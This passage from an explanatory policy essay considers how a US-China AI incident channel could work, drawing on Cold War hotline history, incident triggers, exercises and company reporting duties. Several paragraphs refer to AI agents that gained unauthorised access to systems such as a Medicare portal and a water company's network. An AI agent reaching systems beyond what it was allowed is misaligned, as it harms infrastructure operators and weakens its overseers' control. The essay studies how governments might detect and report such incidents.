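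It is also unclear which ministry would run the desk. In earlier AI talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On the Chinese side, the supporting agencies included the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Bessent and He lead the new dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade consultations. They are senior enough to get decisions made, but a channel that depends on trade talks could stop working during a trade dispute, when each side would be quicker to suspect the other.

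### How often, and about what?

Moscow objected to Carter's arms-control letter, and hotline messages gained emphasis from being rare. Both are reasons to reserve an AI line between leaders for emergencies.

The same rule, that governments may write only about emergencies, would be harmful at the technical desk. A company that finds an agent somewhere it should not be will usually not know for hours or days whether the incident is an emergency. Under this rule, officials would wait until they were sure, although an early notice is far more useful than a late one. They would also have to send their first message to the other side during an emergency. A desk that handled small incidents every month would already know its counterpart's forms, working hours and vocabulary.

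Frequent notices would have drawbacks. Each would reveal something about a company's failures to a government that wants to overtake it. Officials might start filing the notices without reading them. Either side could also bury a serious incident among twenty small ones and later claim to have reported it. Marking each notice with one of two or three agreed levels of urgency would reduce that risk, although the sender would still choose the level.

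Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. The experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

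The Medicare incident would have met Triolo's test if the portal had been in one of the two countries. It might not have met Chan's, because unauthorised access does not always cause serious harm. The water company's case would meet both tests, but on the first night the American company could apply only Triolo's, because it could see where its agent had gone but could not see the pumps. A duty to notify should depend on facts the sender has, so access is the better trigger. To keep the number of notices manageable, the governments could limit the duty to agents that enter listed types of system, such as water, power, hospitals or military networks.

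If the two sides list the systems, a government might infer that anything missing from the list is an acceptable target. No government would promise to report its own secret operations, so in practice any definition would cover accidents but not the deliberate attacks in Sisson's other category. The Americans deliberately left "emergency" undefined in 1963, and a fixed list would suit a technology that changes within months even less. An agreed list could therefore set the minimum, with each side free to write about anything else.

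The two governments could also prepare standard texts in both languages, as Washington and Moscow did with "ATOM 222" and the other codes of 1976. But no one is known to have sent a code during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so agreeing on a text does not guarantee that officials will use it.

### Testing more than the line

An AI channel would need regular tests even more than the hotline did, because its users must be able to confirm that a message comes from the other government. A forged notice telling a utility to block certain addresses could itself cause a failure.

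Technical tests would not have revealed how slowly Moscow's instructions reached its UN ambassador in June 1967. A useful exercise would also cover the steps before and after a message is sent. An American official could give a company a sample of network traffic and time how long the company took to identify the agent responsible. The Chinese desk would then have to get a practice notice to a named engineer at a water company. Both sides could see which step was slowest.

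Both governments would be reluctant to show each other how their infrastructure operators respond at night. Each could run its half of the exercise separately and share only the response times. Even those would reveal weaknesses, and a government that performed badly would be tempted to report better times than it recorded.

The Chinese and US militaries already hold similar talks regularly. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review the year's conduct under their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments had also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Beijing cancelled meetings under the same maritime arrangement in August 2022, after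 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Tests of an AI channel would be most useful if the two governments agreed in advance to continue them during such disputes. As far as is known, the hourly tests on the Moscow line continued through the wars of 1967 and 1973.

### What companies would have to report

An AI crisis channel cannot work if the government does not know what happened. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could agree on when to tell each other. The Australian case supports that order, since OpenAI took at least ten days after learning of the intrusion to tell the government.

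In September 2026 leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that by 31 December they would have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models, and would announce controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". CNA's summary mentions no duty to tell the government if a model does so.

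A legal duty to report incidents would give the technical desk information to send. But a company that expects a lawsuit will have lawyers check each sentence of a report before sending it. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for a very short initial report, with only the time, the systems affected and whether the agent is still running, and by barring its use as an admission of fault. A penalty for late reporting would also give companies a reason not to look closely for incidents. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

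Companies would also worry about what their government passed on to China. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The draft notice gives the addresses the agent used and very little about the model behind it. American engineers may later want to send more, such as details that would help the Chinese find damage, and the company might reasonably object.

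A reporting duty would miss some incidents. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and a person who turned one into an agent on a rented server might never notice that it had reached a Chinese water company. The Chinese engineers would then be the first to know, so the desk would have to accept questions as well as send notices. To answer them, American officials would need to find the server's owner, so the firms that rent out computing power would also need someone on duty at night.
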